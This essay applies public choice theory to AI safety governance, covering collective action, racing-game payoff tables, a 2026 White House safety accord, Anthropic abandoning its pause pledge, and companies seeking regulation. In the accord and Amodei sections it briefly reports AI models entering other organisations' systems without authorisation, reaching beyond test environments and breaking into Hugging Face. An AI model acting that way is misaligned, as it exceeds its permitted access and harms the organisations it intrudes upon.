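# What public choice theory implies for AI safety strategy

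## Public choice theory and the test applied to each case

Public choice theory explains political decisions by assuming that people in politics follow their own interests, as people in markets do. Economists developed it from the late 1940s onward and have since applied it to voters, legislators, officials and the companies that lobby them. Proposals for keeping advanced AI systems from doing serious harm usually describe what the law should require of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. But legislators have to pass such a law, officials have to enforce it against firms with a great deal of money at stake, and the firms have to find it worthwhile to comply. A proposal is more likely to succeed if it does not require all of these people to set their own interests aside.

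### The same person in the market and in politics

The founders of public choice theory presented its assumption that voters and officials are self-interested as a matter of consistency, though it sounds cynical. Economists of the 1950s described a person who buys and sells as looking after himself, while political theorists described the same person as seeking the common good once he voted or took office. In *The Calculus of Consent*, Buchanan and Tullock (1962) complained that nobody had explained how he shifted his "psychological and moral gears" between the two. They proposed assuming that the same values drive him in both roles and seeing what follows.

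Public choice also challenged how mid-century economists compared markets with government. Buchanan (2003), in *Public Choice*, recalled that these economists had catalogued the ways markets fall short of an ideal and assumed that government would correct them, so they were comparing real markets with an imaginary government. Public choice, which he called "politics without romance", supplied a theory of how governments fail, so that people could compare two imperfect institutions.

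Public choice theory assumes less selfishness than its reputation suggests. Buchanan and Tullock allow that a person may be an egoist, an altruist or some mixture of the two. The theory of exchange requires only that each party to a deal disregard the other's interest. In an example they borrow from the economist Philip Wicksteed, Paul repairs tents and may want the money for his church, but the theory predicts his dealings with customers just as well. Similarly, AI founders who wanted profits only to make AI safe would still have reason to fight a rule that took away their lead.

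Buchanan and Tullock offered two versions of the assumption. The wide version holds only that people want different things from politics, which is hard to deny but predicts very little about what governments will do. The narrow version holds that people on average choose more rather than less of something measurable, such as income, and it yields predictions that could prove false. They added that even a successful model would explain only an unknown fraction of political life. Much of the later dispute comes from people who defend the wide version and then draw conclusions from the narrow one.

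### Olson's logic of collective action

The narrow version implies that people with a common interest won't necessarily act together to further it, even if each of them would gain. Olson (1965) argued this in *The Logic of Collective Action*, whereas scholars in several fields had assumed that such people would act together.

Olson starts with the things that groups want, such as a tariff, a law, or a higher price for what they all sell. These are collective goods, meaning that if one member of the group enjoys the good, nobody can feasibly withhold it from the others. A member therefore benefits whether or not they helped to pay for it. In a large group, one member's contribution also makes no noticeable difference to whether the group gets the good, so each member does best to keep their money. Every member reasons the same way, and the group goes without something that all of them want.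 Economists call this a collective action problem, in which a group would gain if all its members contributed, but each member does better by leaving it to the others. The result holds even when every member agrees on the goal and on how to reach it. Olson's best evidence is the state. Governments can draw on patriotism, a common culture and the usefulness of law and order, yet no major state in modern history has managed to support itself on voluntary contributions, so they all levy taxes.

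Group size matters because it affects whether any one member would gain by paying for the good alone. Let V be the good's value to the whole group, F the fraction of that value one member receives, and C the good's cost. A member who pays the entire cost gains FV − C, so he will pay if F is greater than C/V. In a small group F may well be that large, and Olson called such a group "privileged". In a medium-sized group no member would pay for everything, but each one notices whether the others are paying, so a bargain is possible though far from certain. He called a large group "latent" because F is tiny, nobody notices a missing contribution, and the cost of organising rises with every additional member. Even in a small group, each member stops paying when a little more of the good costs more than his own share of the extra gain, regardless of what the others would gain, and the member with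 the largest stake ends up paying most of the cost.

Suppose a safety rule would cost five firms $200 million each and give 100 million households a benefit worth $20 each. The total benefit is $2 billion and the total cost is $1 billion, so the country would gain $1 billion. Suppose also that either side could win by running a $50 million campaign, and that its chance of winning rises in proportion to the money it raises.

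| | Five firms | 100 million households |
|---|---|---|
| Stake of each member | $200 million | $20 |
| Stake of the whole group | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| Equal share of a $50 million campaign | $10 million | $0.50 |
| Rise in the chance of winning from paying that share | 20 percentage points | 1 in 100 million |
| Expected gain to the member who pays it | $40 million | $0.0000002 |

A firm that pays its share can expect four times its money back. It would gain even if it paid for the whole campaign alone, since its F is 0.2 and C/V is only 0.05. For a household, F is smaller than C/V by a factor of 2.5 million. If every household paid fifty cents, each would get $20 in return, but each still does best by keeping its fifty cents. Only the firms have a reason to organise. They have a concentrated interest, meaning a large stake for each of a few parties, while the households have a diffuse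 interest, meaning a small stake for each of very many.

Some large groups do organise, and Olson explained them by selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person has contributed. A union can make membership a condition of employment. American farmers who joined their county Farm Bureau got priority access to the government's agricultural adviser, and the organisation's power in Washington was a by-product of that service. In a later restatement, *collective action* (2008), Olson observed that no major country has most of its consumers in an organisation that works mainly for them, and that the unemployed are not organised anywhere. People who would benefit from safer AI are in much the same position, because no association can deliver a lower risk of catastrophe only to its paying members. The exception is when a donor cares enough about the outcome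 to pay for the whole campaign, which turns a latent group into a privileged one. A handful of rich philanthropists can therefore fund a campaign that millions of households will not.

The argument also does not imply that business always wins. Olson thought single industries were powerful because they contain few firms. Of 421 trade associations in metal products, 153 had fewer than 20 members. Business as a whole is a large latent group, and he pointed out that it had failed to stop progressive taxation and social-welfare legislation. We should expect a few frontier developers to be powerful when they share a grievance, but much less so when they disagree or face another organised interest.

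The first of three further ideas that build on this logic is rational ignorance. A person whose opinion will not change a decision has little reason to study it. Olson noticed that the typical participant in a large meeting prepares badly because the result will affect him in the same way however hard he works. The households in the example may never learn that anyone proposed a rule.

Rent-seeking means spending resources to gain something through political favour instead of by producing something. Tullock analysed it in 1967 and Anne Krueger named it in 1974. If a government can grant a monopoly, several firms will spend money to win it. Buchanan stressed that the losers' money could have produced goods that people value.

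Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers the rules that govern it, or their enforcement, away from the public interest and toward its own. Most accounts go back to the economist George Stigler. Capture does not require bribery. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) instead mentions the industry's greater expertise, its power to set the agenda, and the movement of staff between regulator and regulated.

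Some writers think this is reason enough to pass no AI laws at all. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, expects the largest technology companies to shape any statute meant to constrain them, and prefers to rely on the old general law of contract, fraud and injury. The danger is real, but Buchanan insisted that welfare economists compare markets with governments as they actually work, and courts need the same scrutiny because they also depend on incentives. A household that has lost $20 has no more reason to sue than to lobby, unless a lawyer can pool millions of such claims and take a share of the award.

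### Four questions for a proposal

Buchanan wanted to use public choice theory to design institutions as well as to criticize them. A 2026 column on Econlib describes the positive purpose of his work as a search for rules under which people can gain from acting together. A rule or institution is "incentive-compatible", a term the economist Leonid Hurwicz introduced in the 1970s, if it works as intended when each person involved does what is best for themselves, so it does not depend on goodwill. For example, if one child cuts a cake and another chooses the first piece, the child who cuts has a selfish reason to cut evenly.

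Applying public choice theory to a safety law means asking whether lawmakers gain by passing it, enforcers by enforcing it, firms by obeying it, and later governments by keeping it. The gain may be money, votes, budgets, career advancement or reputation.

*Pass.* The rule in the worked example fails here, because a legislator who votes for it gets no credit from households that have never heard of it and angers five firms that follow every vote.

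Suppose an agency can enforce a statute by taking developers to court. Any fines go to the treasury, but the agency pays its legal bills from a fixed budget, and its director may lose her job if it loses a case. She then has a strong incentive to send warning letters rather than sue.

*Obey.* Suppose a law requires developers to report dangerous failures of their own models. Reporting a failure would cost a firm $50 million in lost sales. The fine for hiding it is $10 million, and the chance of being caught is one in ten. The expected fine is therefore $1 million, so the firm stays silent. To make reporting worthwhile, lawmakers would have to raise the fine above $500 million, or raise it by less and also make discovery more likely.

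A safety law can be hard to keep even when it works. Suppose a parliament forbids a profitable but risky method of training for ten years. The ban works, no accident happens, and voters begin to wonder what it was for, while the profit from lifting it grows every year. A later government can earn the developers' gratitude by repealing the ban, and no organised group will punish it.

The answers depend on one another. A sponsor who lacks votes can win them by exempting the firms that object or by underfunding the agency, and the bill then passes because nobody will enforce it.

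A proposal can get four favourable answers and still be a bad one, because the test only assesses whether a measure would survive self-interested people. A tariff can get all four: legislators please an industry, customs officers have a steady job, importers pay because they cannot otherwise land their goods, and the industry defends the tariff against later governments. Yet consumers may lose more than the producers gain.

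### Is the assumption true?

The hardest fact for the theory to explain is that people vote. On the narrow version, a citizen's gain from voting is pB − C, where p is the chance that his vote decides the election, B is what the better result is worth to him, and C is the trouble of going to vote. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that p was about one in 60 million for the average American in the 2008 presidential election, in which some 130 million people voted. If the better candidate's victory were worth $10,000 to that voter, his expected gain would be a sixtieth of a cent before subtracting C.

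William Riker and Peter Ordeshook had proposed fixing the equation in 1968 by adding a term, D, for the satisfaction of doing one's duty. But any behaviour can be explained by adding a taste for it. In *Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Analysis*, a chapter of *The Reason of Rules* (1985), Geoffrey Brennan and Buchanan, who defend the theory, grant that the model has difficulty explaining voting in large electorates and the voluntary payment of income tax. They also grant that a defender may escape a critic's objection by quietly changing the account of what people want.

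The political scientists Donald Green and Ian Shapiro made that complaint at book length in *Pathologies of Rational Choice Theory* (1994). They reviewed research on elections, legislatures and collective action, and found theorists who fitted explanations to facts already known or made predictions too vague to be proved wrong. These poor tests do not show that self-interest is unimportant. But a case study can have the same flaw if it treats whatever a company did as having been in its interest. To avoid this, it should name the interest beforehand, in money, votes or jobs, and admit when people act against it.

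In a 1987 essay on public choice and public spirit, Steven Kelman pointed to policies that the theory has trouble explaining. American lawmakers of the 1960s and 1970s passed environmental and safety laws over the resistance of organised industries, then deregulated airlines and trucking against the wishes of many of the firms that regulation had sheltered. On Olson's logic alone, none of this should have happened, because the beneficiaries were scattered and mostly silent. Kelman credited ideas about the public good. Buchanan partly allowed for this. He accepted that people in political roles act to some degree on their view of the general interest, but insisted that ordinary incentives still influence them when they do.

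The two sides may be describing different people. Voting takes little effort and one vote rarely changes the result, so a citizen loses little by voting his conscience. A firm that can spend $10 million to protect $200 million has far more at stake, and so does an official whose next job depends on a ruling. If this is right, the assumption of self-interest will be least accurate for voters and most accurate for small groups of people with a lot to lose. Much of the bargaining over frontier AI takes place among such groups.

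Brennan and Buchanan reply that institutions should be able to withstand self-interest even if most people rise above it. A person who hires a builder tries to choose an honest one, but still has a lawyer draw up the contract as if the builder were a rogue, because the contract is meant for that case. David Hume had given the same advice about constitutions, that "every man ought to be supposed a knave".

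They support the advice with an example in which half of all monopolists overcharge by 10, the other half charge a fair price, and the harm equals the square of the overcharge. Those who overcharge do harm of 100 each and the others do none, so the average harm is 50. But the average overcharge is 5, which would do harm of only 25. Anyone who designs rules for the average firm will therefore expect half the damage that actually occurs. With AI the error could be larger, since one reckless developer might do harm that no number of careful ones could undo.

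Goodwill is also fragile when people cannot tell whom they are dealing with. Brennan and Buchanan describe a game in which playing selfishly earns a player $1 more than cooperating if the other player cooperates, and $20 more if the other player is selfish. A player who values the other's dollar at ten cents will cooperate only if he expects about 90 per cent of the people he meets to cooperate. If he expects fewer, he will play selfishly to protect himself, even though he cares about the other player.

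The two authors acknowledge that rules for knaves also constrain officials who mean well. Their example is a balanced-budget rule that stops a far-sighted politician from steadying the economy. This drawback is more serious in AI policy, where a regulator may need to change its requirements within months.

A more awkward objection is that such rules may produce knaves. Bruno Frey, a Swiss economist, made this argument in a 1997 article, "A Constitution for Knaves Crowds Out Civic Virtues". The best-known evidence comes from Haifa, where Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini persuaded six of ten day-care centres to fine parents who collected their children late. Lateness roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. The usual interpretation is that parents who had felt guilty now felt they were paying for a service. The fine was small, and a large one might well have worked,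 so the finding is strongest as evidence against weak penalties. But a legislature under pressure from industry is likely to enact weak penalties, and a modest fine for a missing safety report could lead companies to treat the fine as a business expense and stop seeing the report as a duty. Kelman feared that the theory itself could have a similar effect, because officials who constantly hear that everyone in politics is selfish may come to act selfishly.

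Public choice theory still depends on some public spirit. *Romance or No Romance?*, a 2016 article on Buchanan's debt to Adam Smith and David Hume, finds that his model needs people to have an ethical attitude if they are to defend good rules against rent-seeking. Olson's logic explains why. A good rule is itself a collective good, and any one person seldom gains enough from guarding it to justify the effort. Buchanan and Tullock sensibly concluded in 1962 that self-restraint takes effort, that effort is scarce, and that institutions should therefore require as little of it as possible. A safety regime will need some people to do the right thing against their own interest, but it should not depend on the firms with $200 million to lose doing so.

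## The White House accord of September 2026 and the limits of voluntary pledges

The US government's main response to the AI safety failures of 2026 still depends on the firms. On 29 September, President Donald Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the companies voluntarily promised to monitor and audit their own models. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as chief executives Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, along with Elon Musk for xAI, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In the preceding months, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed tests in which models reached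 beyond their test environments.

### The text and its signatories

The accord fits on one page, with a second for the signatures. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces much of the text, which opens with the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Each company promises four layers of controls and audits:

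- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking into systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and sees that the company fixes any problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls;
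- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives everyone's reports.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. They said that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, and that they would carry out the steps regardless.

The accord sets no penalties and no limit on how fast a company may develop its models, as the economist Li Gan (2026) notes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. It also does not require anyone to publish an audit's results. Illinois has since had to face the separate problem of whether an auditor hired by the company itself can be trusted.

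Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, quoted him as saying that the companies "understand that they have to self-police". He suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over the effort, and promised to name someone to oversee the agreement. His AI adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei was less enthusiastic, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. He stressed that the accord was only "a start" and told reporters that how to address AI's "very real risks" was still under discussion.

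The accord was easy to sign because it demanded little of anyone. Trump opposes federal AI legislation, and an accord let him respond to public fears without a bill, a budget or a vote. The companies got the president's endorsement with little extra effort, since Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already published safety frameworks and let outsiders test some of their models. Nvidia sells chips to companies on every side of the race, and the accord does nothing to reduce their orders. But *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball, 2026) reported that nobody announced any means of enforcement, so there is no enforcer whose incentives one could examine. For Buchanan, a constitution is a set of rules that hold even when the people under them would rather break them, whereas this accord works only if the companies gain by keeping it.

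### Why each firm races

Companies have some reason to run safety controls in any case, since a model that hacks a customer can hurt sales. Slowing down is much harder for them, as a game with two firms shows.

Suppose two firms compete for a prize worth 100. Each can race, or hold back and leave more time for safety work. The risk of a catastrophe that destroys the prize for both is 10 per cent if neither races, 20 per cent if one does and 30 per cent if both do. If both make the same choice, they are equally likely to win. If only one races, it has an 80 per cent chance of winning. A firm's expected payoff is the chance that no catastrophe happens, times its chance of winning, times 100.

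| Payoff to the firm | Its rival holds back | Its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 45 | 16 |
| It races | 64 | 35 |

Each firm does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 64 rather than 45 if the rival holds back, and 35 rather than 16 if the rival races. Both firms therefore race and get 35 each, although both would have got 45 if they had held back. This happens even if the people in charge fear disaster, because the payoffs already include the risk. A firm that starts to race against a rival holding back raises the risk by ten percentage points, which lowers its own payoff by 5, but its better chance of winning adds 24, for a net gain of 19. Its rival loses 29. Safety here is a collective good in Olson's sense, and each firm does best by leaving the other to provide it.

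Suppose that better engineering halves every risk. The payoffs become 47.5 each if both firms hold back, 72 for the racer and 18 for the other if only one races, and 42.5 each if both race. Both firms are better off, but the gain from racing rises from 19 to 24.5, because a firm that races now puts less of its own prize at risk.

If a firm that raced always paid a penalty of 20, it would get 44 against a rival that held back and 15 against one that raced, so it would do better to hold back in both cases. Both firms would then hold back, so neither would pay the penalty, and each would end up 10 better off than without it. If the authorities caught only one racing firm in four, the penalty would have to exceed 76 to deter racing.

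These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on one of them. If racing alone raised a firm's chance of winning to only 56 per cent instead of 80, the firm would do better to hold back. The game applies to markets in which a lead is very valuable. AI executives clearly believe they are in one, though customers who switch easily between models may prove them wrong.

Firms might also hold back without any penalty if they expected to face the same choice again. They release new models every few months, so a firm that raced could find its rival racing in every later round. It would gain 19 once and then lose 10 a round. Holding back is then the better choice if each firm sees at least about a two in three chance that another round will follow on the same terms. That is a modest requirement for companies that have competed for years. But it fails if either firm thinks the current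 round may settle the contest, and a company that believes it is close to building superintelligence has reason to think so. It also fails if a firm can race in secret. Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh likewise found in a 2026 model that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain.

In experiments, people cooperate more than game theory predicts. David Sally reviewed experiments from 1958 to 1992 on games with this structure and found that players cooperated a little under half the time, and much more often when they could talk first. This gives some support to the accord's regular meetings. However, the players were mostly students with a few dollars at stake, who did not answer to investors or risk losing a company.

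### How many firms, and whether restraint spreads

Economists and philosophers have built fuller models of the race, starting with *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In their model, each team has some level of capability and chooses how much of it to give up for safety. The team with the most capability left wins. The winner's chosen safety level, s, is a number between 0 and 1 that equals the chance its system is safe. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. Here e measures enmity between teams, so at e = 1 a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

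If the teams know one another's capabilities, the size of the leader's lead, Δ, limits how safe it can be without being overtaken. If the leader chooses safety level s, the runner-up could overtake by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ, for a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between the teams. It stays behind as long as (1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, so s can be no higher than Δ/e. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.25, and the probability of disaster is 75%. With the same lead and enmity of only 0.2, the leader can be perfectly safe.

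Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found, to their surprise, that teams take greater risks when they know more about one another's capabilities. If so, regular meetings between rivals could do harm when executives learn how close the others are. The model covers a single race with no government or customers, and only the winner can cause a disaster.

More competitors usually make matters worse. University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a 2026 working paper by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn that models how firms divide their resources between speed and safety. In the model, each firm devotes a larger share to speed as more firms enter the market. Some keep racing even when they expect advanced AI to do more harm than good, because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part. Limits on computing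 power do not always help, because where there are few firms, giving them more resources can make the race safer by letting them invest in both speed and safety.

Dziuda concludes that governments might limit the number of competitors and support those that remain. This would alarm a public choice theorist, because firms would lobby heavily for a subsidised licence to be one of three permitted developers, and those already in front would be best placed to win it. The three economists also see merit in a public AI project that puts safety before speed. They assume the project would have this priority, but the minister in charge might well prefer to be first.

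The models differ on whether one firm's restraint spreads to others. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that if a company can credibly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, and everyone may gain. In the two-firm game above, the rival races whatever the other firm does. In Gan's model, the response depends on how large the prize for winning is compared with what every surviving firm keeps whether or not it wins. With the values Gan chose, slight restraint has no effect on rivals, while drastic restraint slows them somewhat. A company's promise of restraint won't slow rivals who don't believe it, and a one-page accord without penalties gives them little reason to believe it.

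### Gan's estimate of what racing costs

Gan tries to measure the difference between racing and a common rule. In Gan's model, three identical labs each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. The race starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Slowing down gives safety research more time to reduce the danger at each stage, so a lab will accept another month of delay if that reduces the danger enough to justify what the lab gives up.

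If all the labs delayed together, they would lose only what impatience takes from a month's wait, which Gan sets at 0.25 per cent, so the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the danger by at least that much. A lab acting alone counts only a third of the danger it adds, so it requires a reduction three times as large, or 0.75 per cent. It would also lose ground in the race for commercial leadership, which raises the required reduction by κ(N − 1)π, where N is the number of labs, π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain, and κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning. With three labs, π at 0.5 and κ at 0.075, this adds 7.5 percentage points. A racing lab therefore accepts a month of delay only if it reduces the danger by about 8.3 per cent, some 33 times what the labs would require if they delayed together.

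| | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Four labs racing | 15 months | 81% |
| Common rule | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, delay of at most a year | 30 months | 47% |

The 18 months and the 75 per cent are assumptions that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that three labs would race at exactly that speed. Only the other rows are results. In the 69-month case, labs use 0.06 per cent of their computing power for capability research, which is close to a halt, and it is hard to imagine companies or governments agreeing to that. The rule that allows a year's delay is much more realistic, but it leaves the risk at nearly half.

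If the chance of catastrophe starts at only 25 per cent, a common rule reduces it to about 4 per cent, a cut of 21 percentage points instead of 69. Below roughly 12 per cent, the contest is no longer needed to explain the race, because impatience and the shared danger would make labs go at least that fast. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers that give median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent, though these do not assume a race at full speed. The calibration is best read as a worked example of how badly incentives could go wrong if the danger is great.

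The model predicts that the accord will not slow the race, because it leaves each lab free to choose its speed. The accord could still reduce risk by making labs do more safety work. When Gan raises every lab's safety spending from 5 to 25 per cent of computing power, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 per cent. Racing labs offset part of the extra safety by raising their capability research from 50 to 75 per cent of computing power. Halving the risks in the two-firm game had a similar effect. Under a common rule, the same safety spending would bring the chance of catastrophe down to 4 per cent, mainly because the rule also holds capability research far below the racing level.

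Gan's model omits foreign rivals and the revenues that labs earn along the way. The labs choose their speed only once, so they cannot watch one another and respond. The common rule maximises the labs' joint profit, which ignores both what the public would gain from earlier AI and what it would lose in a catastrophe. Gan also does not assess how well audits work, so the accord might do more for safety than the model allows, or much less.

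### Anthropic's promise to pause

In a policy published in 2023, Anthropic unilaterally promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind their capabilities. If the theoretical models are right, such a pledge should last while the company loses little by keeping it and disappear once a pause would mean giving up a large prize.

Anthropic dropped the commitment in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that it would not help anyone if the company stopped training models while competitors went ahead. Anthropic also argued in its revised policy that if careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. In place of the commitment, it promised regular public reports on risk, and it separately listed the measures it thought the whole industry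 should adopt.

The timing fits the prediction. Basu reports that by September, a leaked prospectus for Anthropic's share sale described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. But this is a single case, and people who cared only about safety might give the same explanation as the company.

The models help distinguish between the two readings, and they do not entirely support Anthropic. In the two-firm game, a firm that cared only about avoiding catastrophe would hold back even against a racing rival, because doing so would lower the risk from 30 to 20 per cent. In Gan's model, when one lab slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut capability research from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. This is a large reduction, though only about a quarter of what the rule would achieve if it bound every lab. But by Gan's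 formulas, the slower lab's chance of winning drops from one in three to about one in eighty and its expected payoff falls by a fifth, while each rival's payoff roughly doubles.

So a pause by one company would do some good in both models, but its shareholders would hate the cost. Anthropic's argument also depends on the claim that it is more careful than its rivals, and that the frontier would therefore be more dangerous without it. Gan's model cannot be used to test this claim because its labs are identical. The claim may be true, but any company in Anthropic's position would like to believe it, and each competitor can say the same about itself.

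On 18 November 2026 critics published a statement, organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". They accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited the February decision. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

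Public criticism of this kind is the only penalty for breaking a voluntary pledge, and it is probably too weak. In the two-firm game a penalty has to exceed 19 per cent of the prize, which would be $380 billion if the prize were $2 trillion. The criticism also falls most heavily on companies that have promised something, since a developer that never offered to pause has no promise to break. Other companies may conclude it is safer to promise less.

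### What pledges can still do

The accord had a predecessor in July 2023, when seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration on security testing, protection against insiders and sharing information about risks (Akin Gump, *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments*, 2023). More companies joined later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 of the companies, using only what they had disclosed. The average score was 53 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting the files that contain a trained model. Some of them may have had good security that they chose not to describe, but the public could not tell.

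Still, Wang and colleagues could score the companies only because there was a list of promises to score them against. A published standard makes it easier to find out who is falling short, which matters when most people have no reason to investigate for themselves. A journalist can now ask each of the six companies who its external auditor is and which directors sit on its committee.

Lawyers can use a standard too. OpenAI already faces a class action over an incident in which its models broke into the AI company Hugging Face. In negligence cases, American courts accept an industry's own practices as evidence, though not conclusive evidence, of what reasonable care requires. A future plaintiff could cite the defendant's signed promise to keep its models from hacking. The Federal Trade Commission can also pursue a company that deceives customers about what it does, but Duball noticed that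 Trump left the commission out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

Supporters of self-regulation see the accord as more than a stopgap. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed it as in many ways a positive step toward a self-regulatory standard, but said other questions about governing frontier AI remained open. By contrast, Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself would reduce the danger, because the public bears the consequences of the developers' decisions. The models support Pascal's view on speed, but Londono has a better case on ordinary security, since a company that suffers an embarrassing break-in bears part of the harm itself.

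A pledge can also serve as a draft for law. The Biden administration followed the 2023 commitments with an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Once companies have paid for auditors and board committees, a law that requires the same of everyone costs them little and removes the advantage of competitors that have not paid for them, so legislators meet less resistance. But executive orders are easy to revoke, and Trump revoked Biden's on his first day back in office. A law that copied the accord's four layers would last longer and bind every developer, but it would still let each one develop AI as fast as it liked.

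The companies can't easily fill that gap by agreeing among themselves. Gan cites a warning by the law firm Crowell & Moring that even the accord's meetings on safety standards may raise antitrust concerns. A deal between competitors to delay their products would raise more serious ones. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) sets out legislation and regulatory guidance that would let developers work together on safety. Even if all the companies wanted to slow down, they would probably need the government's permission to make an agreement and its help to enforce it.

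## Companies that ask to be regulated, from the 2023 licensing proposal to the 2026 call to slow down

The heads of leading AI companies have asked the US government for rules on their own industry. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed a licensing agency to the Senate in May 2023, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic called in September 2026 for limits on how fast companies advance the frontier. Public choice theory offers two explanations: the companies may want rules that would hurt smaller competitors, or they may want to escape a race that no company can safely leave on its own.

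### What Altman and Amodei proposed

Altman told senators that an agency should license AI systems and have the power to "take that license away and ensure compliance with safety standards". He also wanted tests for dangerous abilities and audits by independent experts. The licence would apply only above a certain level of capability, and he said he did not want to burden startups or open-source projects below it. The economist Bruce Yandle recounts in Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism* that other large companies quickly joined in. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the licence to a driving licence, which a reckless driver can lose. Google also asked for regulation, but wanted to spread the work across several agencies. Congress did not create the licensing agency Altman had proposed.

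The 2026 campaign began with employees. In late July, Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers had signed an open letter. The letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), argues that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and legal tools for a deliberate slowdown, but does not ask for the slowdown itself. By September more than 1,300 people had signed.

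Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). His reasons for slowing down were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and that OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. He proposed three steps.

- Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the same access as its employees, so that they can check its training methods and report incidents. Anthropic promised to do this at once and asked governments to require it of the others.
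- Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
- Democratic governments seek a similar arrangement with authoritarian ones.

Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, soon expressed support. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a broader power to pace the frontier.

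Established companies could use the 2023 licensing proposal to keep newcomers out, because a licence determines who may build advanced AI. The 2026 call to slow down would restrain the companies already building it. The closest commercial equivalent is a cartel, in which competitors agree to produce less.

### How a firm can profit from a rule that binds it

George Stigler of the University of Chicago argued in 1971 that regulation "is acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Economists had usually thought of regulation as protection for the public that officials sometimes bungled. Stigler described it as a trade in which an industry offers politicians votes and money in return for the use of the state's powers. He thought any industry with enough political influence would try to control entry to its market, because a cash subsidy attracts newcomers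 who take a share of it. His examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new major airline start since the board's creation in 1938.

Stigler's theory could not easily explain why an industry would ever lose. His colleague Sam Peltzman corrected it in 1976 by assuming that politicians want support from customers as well as producers. A monopolist's price maximises profit, so a small cut from that price costs the industry almost nothing but pleases every buyer. A politician looking for votes will therefore keep the price somewhat lower. Applied to AI, Peltzman's version implies that a law will usually give something to each organised group, including startups and safety advocates. Evidence that large developers benefit from a law does not prove that their influence produced it.

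A firm can gain from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule hurts its competitors more. Steven Salop and David Scheffman named this strategy "raising rivals' costs" in 1983. For example, a rule that required every developer, whatever its size, to spend $25 million a year on tests, auditors and lawyers could hurt small developers more than large ones.

| | Large developer | Each of ten small developers |
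|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $10 billion | $100 million |
| Annual profit before the rule | $2 billion | $15 million |
| Cost of the rule as a share of revenue | 0.25% | 25% |
| Annual profit after paying for it | $1.975 billion | −$10 million |

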